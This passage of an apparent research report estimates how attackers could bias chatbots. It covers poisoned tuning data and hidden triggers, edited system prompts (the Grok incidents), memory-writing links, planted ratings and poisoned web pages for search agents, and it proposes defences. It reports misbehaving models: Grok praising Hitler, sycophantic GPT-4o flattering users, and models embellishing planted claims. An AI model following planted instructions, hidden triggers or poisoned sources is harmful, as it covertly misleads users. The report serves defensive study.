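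The paper's eleven data-level defences include the random deletion used as a control. The others include searches for unusual word frequencies and four methods that look for odd examples in a numerical representation of the text. None of the word-frequency or model-based filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, although versions of these filters had caught every example in several better-known attacks. The researchers also trained a classifier on real samples of the poison for all four targets, samples that no developer would have. It eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 mini, but the success rates for the other three targets were still between 34% and 56%.

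The attack was less reliable on other models and targets. With 20,000 examples, Qwen3 14B named Reagan in 96% of answers and Catholicism in 12%, while Gemma 4 12B named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%. In a wider test with 30 public figures, most but not all became more popular with the student models, and the size of the change was hard to predict. All the success rates come from questions that ask for a favourite. The paper doesn't test whether a model that names Catholicism as its favourite religion also gives slanted answers about abortion law or church schools.

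Checks on the finished models worked better than checks on the data. In direct questioning, a judge model flagged a model poisoned to favour Reagan as suspicious in 100% of tests, but it also flagged a clean model in 30%. Petri, an automated auditing tool, hardly distinguished the two. Direct questioning and a method that starts the model's answer for it both did substantially worse on a backdoored model, in which references to Reagan triggered a bias towards Catholicism.

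The amount of poisoned data matters more than the success rates for estimating what an attacker needs. The main experiments poisoned every example in the dataset. When the researchers mixed poisoned and clean examples for a Gemma 3 student, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, because the share was 40% in both cases. The type of request also mattered. Training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests made the model name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for 5,000 poisoned answers to more ordinary requests.

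An attacker who wants to conceal the bias therefore needs far more examples. Forty percent of a dataset the size of Alpaca is about 20,800 examples, 400 times as many as the 52 openly slanted answers that shifted opinions of Biden (own arithmetic). A single contractor could not supply that share, but a company that generates most of a developer's tuning data could.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

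*Phantom Transfer* suggests that a developer could weaken hidden poison by diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that dilution can instead strengthen the poison when it has a trigger. The researchers, several from Anthropic and the nonprofit Truthful AI, fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, on different mixtures of poisoned and clean examples.

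In the main experiment, a teacher model told to answer only in German wrote the poisoned examples, which were lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Without that instruction, the same model wrote the clean examples, which were lists for other users. No list contained a German word. A Qwen student trained on only 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. One trained on the same 5,000 plus 100,000 clean lists answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German, and never answered other users in German. For Gemma, adding the clean lists raised the rate for Michael from 0% to 98.7%.

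A Qwen student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the largest mixture, still never answered in German, so longer training does not explain the effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

The same pattern appeared without a teacher model. Six hundred examples that gave a user named Michael outdated names for birds made Qwen write like a 19th-century author in 8.1% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 examples that gave other users current bird names raised this to 71.9%. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. Qwen trained on these examples alone gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time under the same prompt. When four-fifths of the training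 data was clean, it did so 15.7% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael's name), so the student cannot tell which of them goes with German. Clean lists show that the task alone does not. The model predicts the fraction L of the trait that appears on ordinary questions containing the trigger:

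L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent training's tendency to leave the model unchanged. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76% if they closely match the poisoned ones, but leaves it at 3% if they are unrelated (own arithmetic).

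The experiments mostly followed this pattern. Clean data helped only if the poison had a trigger. Removing the names from the prompts reduced the German answers to zero in all nine settings tested. The clean examples also had to resemble the poison. The German answers disappeared when general instruction data replaced all the clean lists. In the cheating experiment, general instruction data still had some effect, with a rate of 9.7%.

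The attack also needed a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen needed about 500 poisoned ones. Adding more clean data weakened the effect once training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The regression model does not explain why Gemma learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

The training algorithm also affected the results, but the evidence conflicts. Clarke and colleagues got no German answers from Gemma with plain SGD, a simple algorithm, whereas *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports subliminal learning with plain SGD, using a different way to bias the teacher.

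### Count, share and contrast

The three main findings seem to contradict each other on how clean data affects poisoning. For backdoors planted with visible examples, the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant as the clean data grew. In *Phantom Transfer*, success depended on the poisoned share of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, adding clean data increased the effect of a fixed amount of poison.

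A trigger could explain much of this, because clean data doesn't contradict the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen behavior. The model learns that link from the poisoned examples alone when the poison is visible, but may need clean examples to learn that the trigger matters when the poison is hidden. *Phantom Transfer*'s main attack has no trigger, so every clean answer to an ordinary request trains the model away from the attacker's preference. Clarke and colleagues cite similar evidence from subliminal learning without a trigger, where the effect nearly disappeared once 25% of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

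How visible the bias is in each example probably matters too. An answer that attacks Biden directly contains a strong signal, while a brief answer about party supplies from a teacher model that likes Reagan contains a very weak one. Yan and colleagues' poisoned examples were visibly biased and limited to one subject, and Alpaca presumably contains little about Biden. The few dozen poisoned examples may therefore have made up most of the data on that subject, which could matter more than their share of the whole dataset, as in pretraining.

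This explanation doesn't cover every result. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on preference tuning in which a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned, even though it had a trigger. They also cite work in which researchers planted a hidden political bias in Qwen3.5-9B by poisoning 0.5% to 20% of 20,000 examples. The strength of the bias did not rise in proportion to the share of poisoned examples.

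An assessor who doesn't know which rule applies can calculate both. The table assumes a tuning set of one million examples or pairs, and every figure in the last two columns is this report's own extrapolation from much smaller datasets.

| Kind of poison | Result it is based on | Needed if the count matters | Needed if the share matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers on one subject | 52 of 52,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
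| Slanted preference pairs, no trigger | 3,500, about 1% of the pairs | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Hidden preference, no trigger | 2,000 of 5,000 | Unlikely to apply | 400,000 |
| Hidden trait with a trigger | 500 with 100,000 clean | 500 | 5,000 |

If an annotator writes 20 examples a day, one person could produce 52 in three working days and 1,000 in ten weeks. Ten people could write 10,000 preference pairs in that time, but without a model to generate the text, they would need about eight working years to write 400,000 hidden examples (own arithmetic). One person inside a vendor is therefore a plausible threat for openly slanted answers on a chosen subject, as long as nobody rejects them. Only a major data supplier could realistically instil a hidden preference that has no trigger. Such preferences could also lead to secret loyalties, in which a model covertly advances a particular actor's interests.

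### Vetting suppliers, limiting shares and testing batches

Since a few openly slanted examples can be enough to bias a model, the main protection is to control who writes the data and to read what they submit. A developer can require vendors to identify the author of each example. It can also check random samples of the authors' work and give questions on disputed subjects to several people who don't know each other. The authorship records would also show which examples to leave out if the developer had to repeat the tuning.

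Automatic filters help against visible poison. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of each tuning example and deleted those with low scores. This reduced negative answers about Biden and OpenAI to about the level of a clean model, but worked less well for abortion. The slanted answers scored badly partly because they did not quite answer the question, so an attacker who wrote better answers might get past the filter. Telling the tuned models to avoid bias had almost no effect on the 7-billion-parameter one, but cut the GPT-3.5 copy's rate of negative answers from 29% to 12%.

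Other filters discard good data along with the poison. Wan and colleagues removed the 6.3% of examples that a partly trained model predicted least well. These included half the poisoned examples, and removing them reduced the error rate to 35.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.0%. For preference data, Baumgärtner and colleagues found that training the reward model and the assistant on separate data made the attack less effective.

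Limiting how much of the dataset comes from any one source works best against the poison that filters miss. If a hidden preference needs about 40% of the data, a cap of 10% per supplier would force an attacker to control at least four suppliers (own arithmetic). The cap has to apply to the model that generated the text as well as the company that sold it, because several vendors may use the same model. A cap would not stop an attack that needs just 52 slanted answers, which are 0.1% of a dataset the size of Alpaca.

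*Homeopathic Learning* complicates this advice, because mixing sources can strengthen a trait that has a trigger. A supplier's formatting could serve as the trigger by accident, if its examples share a template that no other supplier uses. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before combining the data, but they haven't tested this.

A developer can also test the model before and after adding each batch, with everything else the same. The comparison has to use the full mixture, since a batch that looks harmless alone may be harmful when combined with the rest. About a dozen answers from each version would usually be enough to detect a large shift, such as a rise in negative answers from 0% to 40% (own arithmetic, using the sample-size formula given earlier). The questions should cover the subjects in the batch and those an attacker would be likely to choose,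 because general tests of political bias can miss a change on a single subject.

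## Changing system prompts, saved memory and user ratings

A person who can edit a chatbot's system prompt may need only one sentence to change its answers to everyone, compared with the dozens of tuning examples or hundreds of web documents discussed so far. A sentence in saved memory can do the same for a single user, and rating an answer takes just a click. Since these methods need so little text, the estimate depends mainly on who has access, how many users a change reaches and how long it lasts.

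### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs its chatbot Grok on his social network X, where users can put questions to it in public posts. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, an employee changed the prompt for these replies. Grok then kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) puts the length of the episode at a few hours.

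xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that required a specific response on a political topic. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), the company gave this explanation nearly two days after the change. It was at least the second such edit that year. In February, an employee had instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that this person had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation.

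People noticed the May edit because it affected Grok's answers to unrelated questions. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about white farmers. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. She also thought that a mistake had made the answer appear far more often than intended. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

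In the July incident, an update to xAI's code mistakenly added outdated instructions to the prompt for Grok's replies on X at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The chatbot praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, or until about 3 p.m. the next day (own arithmetic). xAI said it first observed the problem that morning, so Grok kept posting for hours after the company knew.

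To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the prompt and tested the results. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the company blamed three instructions. They told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like an engaging human. Together they led Grok to repeat and amplify any hatred already in a thread. None of them mentioned Jews or Hitler, so a reviewer who read them without testing the chatbot could easily have approved them.

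After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to make sure employees could not change them without review. xAI acknowledged, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), that the employee had got around an existing review process. Neither promise prevented the July incident. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. The company updated that history by hand, and anyone who relied on it would have missed the instruction.

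Both incidents were also unusually easy to see because Grok was replying in public. After a similar edit to an assistant used in private chats, each user would see only their own answers. Grok has since become somewhat less visible, because it now answers questions in public posts only for paying subscribers, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*.

### How far a prompt moves political answers

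The New York Times measured a less obvious change by asking Grok the same 41 political questions through its API with system prompts from different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The comparison is close to ideal because the prompt was the main thing that changed. By July 11, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

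One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose with the May 16 prompt, but named the left with the July 6 prompt, which told it to give "politically incorrect" answers. The Times also tested a business version of Grok without these editorial instructions and got much more neutral answers, so the lean came mostly from the prompt.

xAI's control was far from precise. A passage from the Times quoted by FlowingData (2025) adds that about a third of the answers moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Musk also complained about the limits of this method. In a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he said he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A campaign on one policy would be less ambitious than changing a model's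 general politics, and a narrow instruction might well be more reliable. The Times did not test that.

A slant in the prompt can also influence people who work with the model. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which experts followed an AI agent's hidden lean 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The task was low-stakes and fairly neutral, and Lasser suspects that people are harder to influence on matters they care about.

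### Prompt changes since Grok

The US government's chatbot on America.gov may be a more recent case. After its launch on September 29, 2026, it contradicted Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it then stopped answering some political questions but still corrected other claims by Trump. The headline of Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) presents this as a deliberate change, but the article, based on a CNN fact check, says only that the administration appears to have changed the chatbot deliberately. Users cannot tell from the answers whether an operator edited the prompt, added a filter or switched models.

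Other prompt changes are harmless. OpenAI instructed its programming tool Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, apparently because ChatGPT had started mentioning goblins oddly often. The example comes from *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026), a Greek in.gr article on hidden prompts that a hobbyist extracted from popular chatbots. The prompts ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words. The line about political correctness that xAI blamed in July has 18 words, which would be less than 1% of the shortest of these prompts (own arithmetic).

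### Links that write to an assistant's memory

An outsider can try to change an assistant's saved memory without access to the developer's systems. Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning, in which a company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. When a visitor clicks the button, their assistant opens with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations.

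Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, and some had probably used ready-made tools that add such a button to a website. Microsoft warns that the same trick could make an assistant rely on one news outlet, but this example is hypothetical.

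These figures are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later answers changed. Its example, an invented website that ends up in an assistant's list of trusted sources, shows that the instruction can be stored but not how much it affects recommendations. Microsoft also says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. It warns that a reader's assistant "may already be compromised", which is possible, but this evidence does not show it.

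Each success changes only one account, so the number of people affected is roughly:

people affected = visitors × share who click × share whose assistant saves the instruction × share whose later answers change

Suppose a campaign's website gets a million visitors, 1% of them click the button, and the last two shares are both 50%. The campaign would then affect 2,500 people (own arithmetic, with assumed rates). Many of them would probably agree with the campaign already, since they chose to visit its website. The campaign needs more visitors to reach more people, because a longer or better instruction helps only a little.

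Instructions hidden in emails and web pages can also get into an assistant's memory. They state what the assistant should do in future conversations, rather than persuading it through a page's content.

### Planting facts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

Outsiders have long tried to change chatbots by talking to them. In March 2016, Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day of launching it because users had got it to post racist messages. Users can influence current assistants more slowly, through the ratings that developers may train on.

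*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could plant a false fact this way. A user can only prompt the model and rate its answers, so the researchers asked the model to choose at random between a false statement and an ordinary one, and gave a thumbs-up when it chose the false one. They then trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 ratings, including 200 (10%) from the attacker.

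The false facts were about invented animals. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The rate rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included questions like those other users might ask. When the researchers wrote the poisoned answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do, the rate was 97%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would not have noticed the attack.

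Open-ended answers were much harder to change. When the researchers asked about the invented animals or false financial news, the model answered normally, even with datasets of up to 5,000 ratings and as many as 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the planted material in 16% of answers. People mostly ask chatbots open-ended questions, so these lower figures better indicate what users would see.

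The exception was computer code. With 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hilel and colleagues suggest that ratings can strengthen something a model can already do more easily than they can teach it a new fact. This could help a viewpoint campaign, since any large model can already write the case against export controls and would only have to do so more often. But they did not test opinions, and a model trained to present both sides might be harder to shift.

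### Would it work among millions of ratings?

In a service with millions of users, the attacker's ratings would be a tiny fraction of the total. Suppose the developer trains on ten million ratings. If only the number of poisoned ratings matters, the attacker still needs 200, which one person could submit in a day. If poisoned ratings must make up 10% of the total, the attacker needs a million, which would take ten people submitting 200 each a day about 16 months (own arithmetic).

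Hilel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters most, but their results on false financial news show some dilution by ordinary ratings. In an earlier version of the paper, 1,000 poisoned ratings raised the rate at which the model preferred the false story from 27% to 85% when there were 2,000 ordinary ratings, and from 32% to 73% when there were 10,000. The increase fell from 58 points to 41. If it shrank by the same proportion with every further fivefold increase in ordinary ratings, about 9 points would remain at ten million (own arithmetic). Two data points are far too few to support that extrapolation, but they suggest that the effect doesn't depend only on the number of poisoned ratings or only on their share. The current version gives the ratio of poisoned to ordinary ratings for the 73% result as 1 to 100, whereas the earlier figures imply 1 to 10.

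Commercial training also differs from the experiment in ways that probably make the attack harder. Hilel and colleagues trained the model directly on the conversations the attacker had rated. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes having a model write new answers and scoring them with several reward signals, one of which can be based on users' ratings. The attacker's false statement would then affect the model only if it changed how that signal scored other answers and the other signals did not outweigh it. The training method may matter too. With a second method, DPO, Hilel and colleagues report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers, although they call the effects comparable. They contacted major providers about the vulnerability but could not test the providers' safeguards.

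### The GPT-4o rollback

Pooled ratings can help change a public chatbot even without an attacker, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On April 24 and 25, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

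The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI did not measure how much of the change came from the ratings alone.

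This is good evidence that ratings can influence a large service, but weak evidence that a small group could steer one. Millions of people like being agreed with, so their ratings favored the same behavior. A group campaigning against export controls would have to influence the model with a few ratings among many from people with other views or none. A sycophantic model also agrees with users on both sides of a dispute, so it favors neither side.

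The rollback is better evidence about whether a developer would catch such a change before release. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. That trial measured success partly by users' ratings, so it rewarded sycophancy, as the training had. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

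### People, reach and traces

The table compares the three routes. The entries on persistence and traces combine the evidence above with this report's own judgment.

| | System prompt | Saved memory | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | One insider, or an outsider who recruits one or breaks in | One person with a website, and a click from every user affected | One person if 200 ratings are enough, otherwise a large group |
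| Users reached | Everyone who uses that product | One for each successful click | Everyone who uses a model trained on the ratings |
| Persistence | Until someone reverses the edit, which took hours in both Grok incidents | Until the user deletes the entry | Until the developer restores or retrains the model, which took days for GPT-4o |
| Traces | The company's edit records, and the published prompt if it is complete | The link and the saved entry | The rated conversations and the accounts behind them |

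The times in the table come from glaring changes. A subtle slant on one policy, introduced by any of these routes, could last much longer. Among outsiders, only the largest attacker could plausibly afford to recruit an employee with access to the prompt. Nothing in the Grok incidents suggests that an outsider was involved.

### Approvals, visible memory and limits on ratings

The best protection for a system prompt is to require a second person to approve every change, with software that blocks unapproved ones. The May incident showed that a written policy is not enough. The rule also has to cover the code that assembles the prompt, because the July instructions came back through a code update. Before release, the developer can ask the chatbot the same political questions with the old and new prompts, as the Times did with Grok.

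Publishing the prompt lets outsiders do this too, provided the published text is what the chatbot uses. Willison recommended that xAI update its public collection automatically whenever it releases a new prompt. Publication might also discourage an insider, since journalists and competitors could see a slanted instruction within minutes.

Users need to be able to see and delete what an assistant has saved to memory. Copilot has a page for this, and Microsoft advises people to check it for entries they don't remember making, though few are likely to do so regularly. An assistant could instead require the user's approval before saving anything from a conversation that began with a link. Microsoft also separates users' instructions from outside content, but this may not help with a pre-filled request, which arrives as if the user had typed it. Companies can search their email and chat systems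 for links that carry such requests, and Microsoft has published searches for this.

A developer can limit how many ratings it uses from any one account. If it used at most ten per account in each round of training, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 200 ratings and 100,000 accounts to supply a million (own arithmetic). Needing 20 accounts would barely slow down a group of ten people, so the limit works best if the developer also looks for many new accounts rating answers on the same subject. It could also discard ratings of answers that the user had dictated, which would remove most of the poisoned data in Hilel and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI's detailed report on the GPT-4o rollback doesn't mention a limit per account. The company did promise to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it said it was changing how it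 collects feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

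## Planting or editing pages that chatbots retrieve

Unlike a system prompt, an attacker's web page reaches the model only when a search returns it. Even then, the model may ignore the page or reject its claims.

### Why closed collections make the attack look easy

Much of the early research tested little beyond whether a model's answers follow the planted text. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou and colleagues attacked systems that answer from a fixed collection of documents. They added five texts for each targeted question to a collection of millions. The systems then gave the attacker's answer 90% to 97% of the time, according to *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

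The experiment showed that a large collection offers little protection, because the retriever passes only the closest few matches to the model. But it assumed that the attacker could write to the collection, whereas a page on the open web must also rank in the search results. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, who planted invented names in the search results of research agents, point out that ranking is hard enough to sustain a search optimisation industry of more than $80 billion a year.

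Generative engine optimisation (GEO) adapts that trade to chatbots. In the 2024 study that introduced the idea, authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics were found to affect whether a source appeared in a model's answer. Much of this is ordinary marketing, and some of it makes pages better. The same techniques would work for a think tank's briefing on export controls or a review of a product that doesn't exist. In March 2026, Chinese state television accused commercial operators of promoting such a product. GEO can make a model more likely to use a page, but the page still has to rank well enough for the model to receive it.

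### Research agents and the same few forum pages

Zhang and colleagues measured both hurdles using live web searches. They tested three open-source deep-research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which split a question into many searches and write a report with citations. The 176 questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, finding a place for brunch and choosing antivirus software.

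User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved at least one user-written page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions about comparing products. Even when an agent runs many searches, an attacker could therefore reach many questions on a topic through a single page.

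The researchers then simulated an attack without changing anything on the live web. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often. They intercepted the agent's search results and, whenever that page appeared, added about 13 words to it promoting an invented product or business. The table shows the results.

| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invention, when returned | Report named the invention, all runs | Report cited the altered page, all runs |
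|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 60.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 55.2% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 34.4% |

According to the paper's detailed results, 38% to 51% of reports named the invention when the agent had received the altered page. The abstract describes this range as the share of reports that cited the planted content. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the invention and 34% to 61% cited the page. Multiplying the abstract's two ranges therefore gives the overall mention rate, and treating 38% to 51% as the overall rate would overstate the attack's success. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall mention rate to between 33% and 46%.

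The figure of 13 words assumes that the search engine's summary of a page would include the planted sentence. In this test the agents read only that summary, about 25 words long, because Reddit blocks their requests for the full thread. The simulation added the planted sentence to the summary. A real search engine chooses which sentences to show and might never show a comment at the bottom of a long thread.

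A second test avoided this problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic, or 0.5% to 3.9% of the text the agents retrieved. The invented name then appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports. The attack therefore doesn't need a place in the summary, but this test used a paragraph on each of several pages rather than one short sentence.

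Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the rates. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. The researchers chose pages from the agents' search records, which an outsider would not have, and no moderator deleted the planted text. But the researchers always put the text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to miss it.

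Zhang and colleagues counted the sources that two commercial agents cited for the same 176 questions. They did not attack any commercial agent, because that would have meant publishing false recommendations where real people could find them. User-generated content made up 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). Some of the user-generated pages that Gemini cited recurred in every topic. An agent can read pages that it doesn't cite, so these figures are minimums. They suggest that Gemini is more exposed to edited forum pages than OpenAI's agent, but they don't measure how often an attack on either would succeed.

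### Invented brands in real search results

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) assumed the attacker had already got pages retrieved and tested whether those pages would mislead newer models. Their benchmark, FORGE, covers 225 real products and services in 15 categories. For each one, they saved ten search results, mostly in Chinese. They replaced the main real brand in the top three results with an invented one, left the rest of the text unchanged and asked 12 models for a recommendation. They counted a model as misled whenever its answer named the invented brand.

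The fooled rate ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the weakest open-weight (downloadable) model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate among the closed models, at 49.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the fake brand about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, so a larger model was not necessarily safer. Chance matches hardly affected the results, because the models named an invented brand in only 0.3% of answers when they had no search results.

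The single polluted page in the paper's title fooled models in 2% to 27% of cases when it was the top search result. In second to tenth place, it fooled them only 1% to 4% of the time. The 2% to 27% range covers six open-weight models and only the three categories of digital products, so 27% is about 12 products out of 45 (own arithmetic). Digital products were among the hardest to fake, so a single page might do better in an easier category.

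Outsiders can often write on the page that ranks first. In this sample, 52.4% of first results were on sites with user-generated content, compared with 25.3% of second results. But the main test swapped the brand named in existing text, which a forum user usually cannot do to someone else's post. The swap also removed the strongest competitor from the page. Adding a promotional paragraph and leaving the real brands in place is closer to posting a comment, and it was the least effective method on average. An entirely invented review worked better than the brand swap on 11 of the 12 models, but the attacker would have to get that review to the top of the results.

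Models were easiest to fool where they knew least about the real brands. Fake brands had an average success rate of 81.7% for restaurants, 60.0% for supplements, and 22.8% for phones and computers. Luo and Chen also asked the six open-weight models for recommendations without search results. Fake brands succeeded less often in categories where the models tended to name the same real brands (a correlation of −0.65). Fifteen categories are too few to rule out other explanations, but the pattern fits the idea that knowledge from pretraining protects a model from a false page.

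Reasoning before answering raised the fooled rate by 18 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B and by 9 in GLM-4.6V-Flash, the two models tested with it switched on and off. Both are small, so the result may not apply to the largest models. However, when the open-weight models mentioned a fake brand and then rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they recommended it. A little reasoning may lead a model to accept planted evidence that a longer check can expose.

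Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also embellished what they had read. They described an invented brand of screen protector as popular in online communities, although that claim appeared in none of the altered pages. An assessor who searches answers only for phrases from the planted page would miss such additions.

### When several sources agree

The number of sources that seem to agree can matter more than the text of any one page. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They counted an attack as successful only if the model endorsed the attacker's product or service. Each model answered every question once with ordinary search results and six times with different kinds of planted content, for 308 cases per model. The researchers made sure the first search returned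 the planted pages, but the models could search again.

Success rates averaged 13.4% and ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The order was reversed in FORGE, where Gemini 3 Flash resisted best and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the fake brand in half its answers. The studies' designs may explain the difference. FORGE hid the invented brand inside genuine reviews and gave the model no chance to look further. In the endorsement study, the planted pages were entirely new, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged them as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. Whatever the reason, neither test measures how well a model resists planted pages in general.

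Instructions hidden in a page's code succeeded 0.3% of the time. A single page that posed as an institution succeeded 14.2% of the time. The rate was 24.8% for three sources that seemed to agree independently and 37.2% for three that also cited one another. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, one source succeeded in 39% of cases, two in 55% and three in 77%. Repeating the same source made no difference.

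The position of the pages in the results had no significant effect in that test, which seems to contradict FORGE. This may be because Luo and Chen moved a single page, while Chen and colleagues compared positions for groups of three. Three pages that agree may work anywhere in the list, even if a single page may need to be first. A group of ten people could easily publish three different sources, but getting all three into the same ten results is harder, and the study didn't test that.

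The average success rate would fall from 13.4% to about 3% if searches returned the planted pages only 21.5% of the time, as in Zhang and colleagues' questions about supplements. It would fall to about 10% if they did so 76.2% of the time, the highest exposure for a single page in the main experiment. Both results are rough estimates (own arithmetic), because the exposure figures come from different pages and questions.

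Some attacks changed an answer without producing an endorsement. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it had moved toward the attacker's aim, then subtracted the score of the answer produced from clean search results. Of the failed attacks that used three sources citing one another, 15.0% still moved the answer by at least 0.3. The figure was 2.5% for hidden instructions, which hardly ever worked, so ordinary variation between answers probably accounts for only a small part of the 15.0%. Counting only endorsements would miss these partial shifts when measuring a viewpoint campaign.

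### Changing answers on contested questions

In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved from products to questions such as whether abortion should be legal. They returned to a closed collection, this time of about 500,000 documents, and chose 30 topics from ProCon.org, which collects arguments for and against public policies. For each topic, they took 3 to 10 documents that already argued for the side they wanted and added a short text that made the retriever rank them higher. The system passed only three documents to the model, so a few promoted ones could keep out those that argued for the other side.

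The attack shifted the answer to the side the attacker wanted on 30% to 57% of topics, depending on the model, the retriever and the direction. When the researchers asked the same questions twice without an attack, 7% to 10% of answers changed, so random variation explains only a small part of the result. The average shift was about 0.46 on a scale where moving from full opposition to full support counts as 2.

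With only thirty topics, each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the success rate. The paper reports both 53% and 63% for what appears to be the same test on Llama 3, a difference of three topics. The models that wrote the answers were Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, which are all far less capable than current assistants. With a recent retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the success rate fell to between 30% and 40%.

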